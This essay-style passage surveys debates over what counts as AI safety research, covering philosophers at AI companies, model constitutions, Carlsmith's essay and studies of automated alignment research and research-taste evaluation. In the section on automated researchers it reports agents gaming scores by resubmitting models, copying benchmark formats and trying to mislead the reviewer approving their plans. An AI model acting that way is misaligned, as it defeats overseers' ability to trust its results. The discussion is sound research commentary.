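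On that view, a sociologist who studies why staff keep quiet about a faulty model is working on the system's safety as directly as the programmer who fixes the model. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of safety arguments in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic. They warn that appointing an official critic achieves little unless that person has access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. A philosopher hired to question a company's safety claims would need the same things.

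This is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. They object to an engineering definition that would exclude proposals for governing AI, and Kroll and colleagues regard governance as part of safety. Singhal wants society, not the developer, to decide which risks are tolerable, and Yu and colleagues want the public to help design the tests. All of them would find a field of only machine learning researchers too narrow.

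They disagree about whether AI safety should cover future systems. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from "hypothetical future inventions", especially when these questions distract from how existing systems fail. That would exclude Bostrom's arguments and probably most work on shutting down superintelligent agents, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as central to the field.

This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. Kroll and colleagues blame disasters partly on people's limited imagination about what could go wrong, and recommend the premortem, an exercise in which a team assumes its project has already failed and works out why. A team planning to build a machine more capable than its designers could hold a premortem before it had a design, and would soon ask what goals the machine might have and whether anyone could still switch it off.

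## 2026: philosophers in AI companies, and whether conceptual research can be checked

AI companies have begun to hire philosophers, whose work an engineering definition of AI safety would leave out. WIRED counted at least ten philosophers at Google DeepMind and four at Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, says the company has "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

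Harding and Kirk-Giannini could have used evidence like this, since the people a company employs are a better guide than its mission statement to how it applies the concept of AI safety. The hires are weak evidence against the idea that companies want only engineers, because fourteen people are very few for companies that employ thousands, and a company can have reasons other than safety for hiring a philosopher.

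### What the companies want

The Economist reported on the hiring in June 2026. A Chinese-language summary of its report, 蕃新聞's *哲學系大翻身！* (2026), also lists OpenAI and IBM among the employers. The philosophers assess how a model might affect society and discuss with engineers how it should reason and which principles it should follow, but they don't write code.

Some of this work borrows from Socrates, who taught by asking questions until his pupils noticed their own contradictions. Researchers want a model to question its draft answer in the same way before giving it, and to admit when it doesn't know something. An engineer could have thought of both ideas without studying philosophy, and can measure whether they reduce mistakes. Philosophers are harder to replace when a model gives advice on medical decisions or privacy, because reasonable principles conflict there and no agreed correct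 answers exist to check the advice against.

Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote the Economist's report, expects regulation to make models more deontological. In an interview carried by the radio station WEKU (2026), he argued that laws are deontological because they forbid acts whatever the outcome or the intention. This is only partly true. Whether a killing is murder or manslaughter often depends on what the killer intended, and the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" weighs costs against benefits. A model can also obey a list of prohibitions without accepting a deontological theory, so it may avoid the bad conclusions that D'Alessandro thinks some of those theories lead to.

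The Economist also pointed out that US philosophy graduates had an unemployment rate of about 5.1% in 2024, compared with roughly 7% for computer science graduates. Humphreys (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Why you should quit the coding job and retrain as a philosopher*. A few dozen jobs at AI companies are too few to affect national rates, so these figures are almost no evidence of demand for philosophers in AI safety.

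### Two documents about how a model should behave

Amanda Askell, who argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists, has a doctorate in philosophy. By May 2025 she was head of "character training" at Anthropic, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Anthropic’s Claude* (2025). In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Askell and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher at the company, were among the constitution's main authors.

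In one passage, Anthropic says it wants Claude to practically never lie, even in the small ways that most people think are kind, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Philosophers have disagreed about such lies for centuries. A utilitarian would allow one if it did more good than harm, while Kant wouldn't allow a lie even to a murderer asking where his intended victim is. Anthropic's position is close to Kant's, but it doesn't make honesty absolute.

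The same passage covers false impressions that Claude intentionally creates with true statements or selective framing. The car chatbot that mentioned one safety award and left out a better one might therefore break the rule. But Anthropic's wording still requires intent, which Tarsney wanted to remove from the definition of deception. If the chatbot was only imitating car advertisements, it deceived the customer by Tarsney's definition but didn't break this rule.

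Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to produce much of the training data, including conversations in which the constitution matters, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. A philosopher's wording can therefore affect the model's behaviour, but only through a model's interpretation of it. Somebody still has to check whether Claude understands "intentionally" as the constitution's writers meant it.

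OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026. It now has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

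This takes a position on the question Gabriel raised in 2020, whether an aligned system should follow people's instructions, their interests or something else. OpenAI treats instructions as evidence of what people value. On this view the shopping assistant wouldn't keep buying wine for ever, but it is less clear whether it should take account of its user's drinking problem. Care is a reason to do so, but human agency is a reason to leave the decision to him, so the model has to use judgement. OpenAI accepts this, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

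Since 2024 OpenAI has taught its reasoning models the text of its safety rules and trained them to think about those rules before they answer. It is now also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

These documents partly support the engineer's view that philosophers should write down the values and leave the rest to others, since both companies put values into a text and then train models on it. But when a company relies more on a model's judgement, the text settles less in advance, and the people who write it have more need to see how trained models apply it.

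### Working for the company

蕃新聞 reports that some academics fear that companies hire philosophers to look ethical and won't let them influence products. Others fear that philosophers who depend on companies will lose their independence.

The first worry doesn't fit Anthropic very well, since philosophers there helped write a document that the company trains its models on. The second is more serious, because an employer chooses the questions. Anthropic has an obvious use for someone who can explain when a true statement is misleading, but less use for someone who asks whether a private company is entitled to choose the values of a system that millions of people consult. Political philosophers might think the question about entitlement is more important.

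The effect may reach philosophers who never join a company. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer programme that prepares graduate students "to supply the skills that AI firms are demanding". Philosophers who understand how models work will probably write better papers about them. But a student who hopes for one of these jobs also has a reason to write about honesty in chatbots rather than who should own them.

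On the other hand, an outsider can easily be ignored. An employee is likely to have more information and influence than a professor, and works near people who can train models. Thornley needed such people to get from a theorem to an experiment. But an employee may lack the protection from retaliation that Kroll and colleagues want for official critics.

Carlsmith published an essay in 2026 with a note that he spoke only for himself and that Anthropic's communications staff hadn't reviewed it. At least one company philosopher can therefore publish without clearance. But his essay doesn't attack Anthropic, so it shows little about how much criticism the company would tolerate. For now, AI companies' hiring of philosophers probably widens the field, because it adds people without taking any from universities that want to keep them. That could change if the universities came to depend on the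 same companies for money and jobs.

### Philosophy for unfamiliar cases

In his essay, Carlsmith asks how far alignment is a philosophical problem. He starts from a difficulty that machine learning researchers already recognise. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that learns to clean in an office and then has to work in a factory. Carlsmith thinks people face a similar difficulty whenever they apply a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case, and that philosophers have a method for dealing with it.

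Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most people would deny that she knows the time. A philosopher can change the definition to fit this judgement, or keep the definition and reject the judgement. By revising definitions and judgements in this way, philosophers hope to make the two fit together, which is called reflective equilibrium.

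Advanced AI systems will also need to extend concepts, sometimes to cases that no human has faced. Many copies of a model can run at once, and each may lose its memory when a conversation ends. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* quotes a document about Claude whose writers wonder how a model should feel about this. Human philosophers have written a great deal about personal identity without having to deal with being copied themselves.

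Carlsmith wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy. He chooses that word over "correct" because some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who start from the same moral outlook could extend it to pigs in different ways, and could care very much which way an AI system chose. If so, teaching a system philosophy may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. People also reflect in different ways, so somebody has to decide whose way a system should learn, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle who that should be or whose way they should choose.

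He distinguishes two things a system would need, the capability to do philosophy that people would endorse and the disposition to do it. A model with the capability but not the disposition might write an excellent essay on why a sales technique is manipulative and then use the technique on a customer.

Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to get the capability by default, though perhaps later than people would like. He worries more about the disposition, which he treats as a problem of elicitation, AI researchers' word for getting a model to use an ability it has. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability also separates capability from disposition. A model could be good at philosophy and still produce arguments that merely please the user. On this view, getting good philosophy from a model is a hard case of a problem developers already have, and doesn't require an entirely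 new kind of research.

Carlsmith also thinks some writers exaggerate philosophy's importance. Nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone, lie about its motives or copy itself to another server without permission. People often get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, without disastrous results. When a well-behaved system is unsure about such a question, it can often ask. He would therefore first build systems that don't go rogue, and then use them to help with the harder philosophy.

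Manipulation is his main example of a question that can't wait. A system far more capable than people could influence them in ways they don't understand, so they couldn't judge for themselves whether it was manipulating them. They would have to rely on the system to apply the concept of manipulation as they would want. Having the system ask people for guidance might not help, because the way it asked could itself be manipulative.

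One reader of the essay worried that if AI systems become better than people at nearly everything except philosophy, it might by then be too late to stop. Carlsmith would presumably reply that AI systems will become good at philosophy too, but he admits that the timing matters. He also partly concedes another weak point in his argument. Developers have to recognise good philosophy to elicit it from a model, and philosophy, particularly ethics, may be unusually hard to evaluate.

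### Research with a score

Critics of conceptual research have often complained that nobody can tell when it is right. Carlsmith himself defines it as research that is hard to evaluate by experiment or formal methods. The complaint has become more pressing now that AI systems do some safety research, because people need to know which of it to trust.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that are easy to score, including deception, flattery, social bias and reward hacking, and small open models that showed them. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and saw its score before trying again.

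The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest on 40% of the questions and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed 0.3/0.6, or half, of the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across several benchmarks, which discouraged them from fixing one symptom and neglecting the others. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while a method that closes 50% on both scores 0.5.

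The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. In another 30 runs, the agents started from the humans' ideas and did no better than when they chose their own direction.

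The comparison is not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the humans, the agents could repeatedly improve their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, while the humans had about four ideas for each failure. Some of that advantage is luck. If every method were equally good and every score contained random error with the same spread, the best of 150 scores would typically be about two and a half standard deviations too high, and the best of four only about one.

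Even so, it matters that agents costing roughly $4 an hour could find methods that work. Much of the engineering in AI safety is this kind of trial and improvement. If AI systems take over more of it, people will have more time to decide what to measure, which Chen and colleagues leave to humans.

That decision involves some philosophy. Their agents reduced "deception", defined as a model stating under pressure something it knows to be false. This definition assumes that researchers can say what a model knows, which Herrmann and Levinstein found difficult, and it wouldn't cover the car chatbot. An agent can improve the score without asking whether the definition is good. The agents also have nothing to improve when nobody has noticed a failure or built a benchmark for it.

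A score also doesn't remove the need for supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. In 10, an agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but the agents did little to hide the cheating.

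They chose measurable failures partly because these are safer to hand over to AI. They cite a 2026 paper by Geoffrey Irving and three colleagues, who argue that automated research is more dangerous when people have to judge it, because flawed judges let mistakes through. Irving had the same worry about human judges when he and Askell proposed experiments on debate.

### Research that experts have to judge

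Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied one task that has no such score, choosing between research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 questions. Ten human researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people reading each one. The raters first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

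At the start, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that human researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. To get this figure, they took one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. The figure was 83% for pairs in which the same second person had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these. Both figures measure how well experts agree on easy cases.

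The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55, and the others scored lower, down to about 41%. Random guessing would get 46 right on average. Fable 5's score could be luck, because Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would also typically get about 55. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it improved on a harder version of the test too, so its result may not be luck.

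Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this one. Baig and colleagues still think future models could catch up with the experts, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

Some of the difficulty may be elicitation, as Carlsmith would expect. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved the models' performance by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three pairs. The models' preferences also changed with the order of the two proposals.

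The human reviewers may also have been rushed. A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Reviewers who had a day might agree more, or find better reasons to disagree.

Recordings of the discussions show why experts disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work. More time would help with both. In 23% they made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work on other models, and an experiment might eventually settle these. In another 21% they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. That is partly a disagreement about values, and running the proposed experiment wouldn't resolve it.

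The two studies differ in that Chen and colleagues had a score and Baig and colleagues didn't. They don't show that engineering succeeded where philosophy failed, since all the proposals in TASTE were for experiments. An engineer who rejects a philosopher's paper because experts can't agree about it should be equally worried about how engineers choose their next project.

The problem extends beyond safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas of AI later did. The agents fell well short, and were better at finding the general directions a community worked on than at choosing the concrete approaches it pursued. This comparison treats a community's later papers as the standard of good taste. Because communities can be wrong, experts also judged some of the ideas that nobody had pursued, without being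 told where the ideas came from.

### Which parts of an argument can be checked

A badly chosen experiment still produces a result, and people may stop after enough bad results, but a bad argument about superintelligence can survive for decades because nobody can test it on a machine that doesn't exist. Baig and colleagues make a related point about safety research in general, which often has to forecast the risks of future systems or decide what a model believes and intends.

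Most conceptual papers have some parts that other people can check. A mathematician can verify Thornley's theorems without having an opinion about AI. Levinstein and Herrmann could test their view of belief by adding the word "not" to some sentences. The proofs in Gallow's paper are fine, and the dispute is over the assumption that desires are independent, so readers can at least see which assumption they disagree about. They can't do that with a forecast built on several vague assumptions.

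In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) try to measure how well AI models handle such arguments. They combine three benchmarks for the kind of reasoning people use in philosophy and in forecasting AI's future, where there is little practical feedback. Their main dataset relies on experts' ratings of arguments. This is a sensible start, since nobody has an answer key, but a high score would show only that a model agrees with the experts, not that the experts are right. A panel that took Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis for granted might rate Gallow's objections poorly, and a model trained to agree with that panel would learn to do the same.

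In the TASTE discussions, a researcher who had misread a proposal could recognise the mistake once a colleague pointed it out, even though nobody knew which proposal was really better. This suggests that evaluators could instead test whether an objection changes the minds of people who have good reason to resist it, and whether they still accept it after hearing the best reply. This test is close to the debates Irving and Askell proposed in 2019 and has the same weakness, because a persuasive objection might change people's minds even if it is false.
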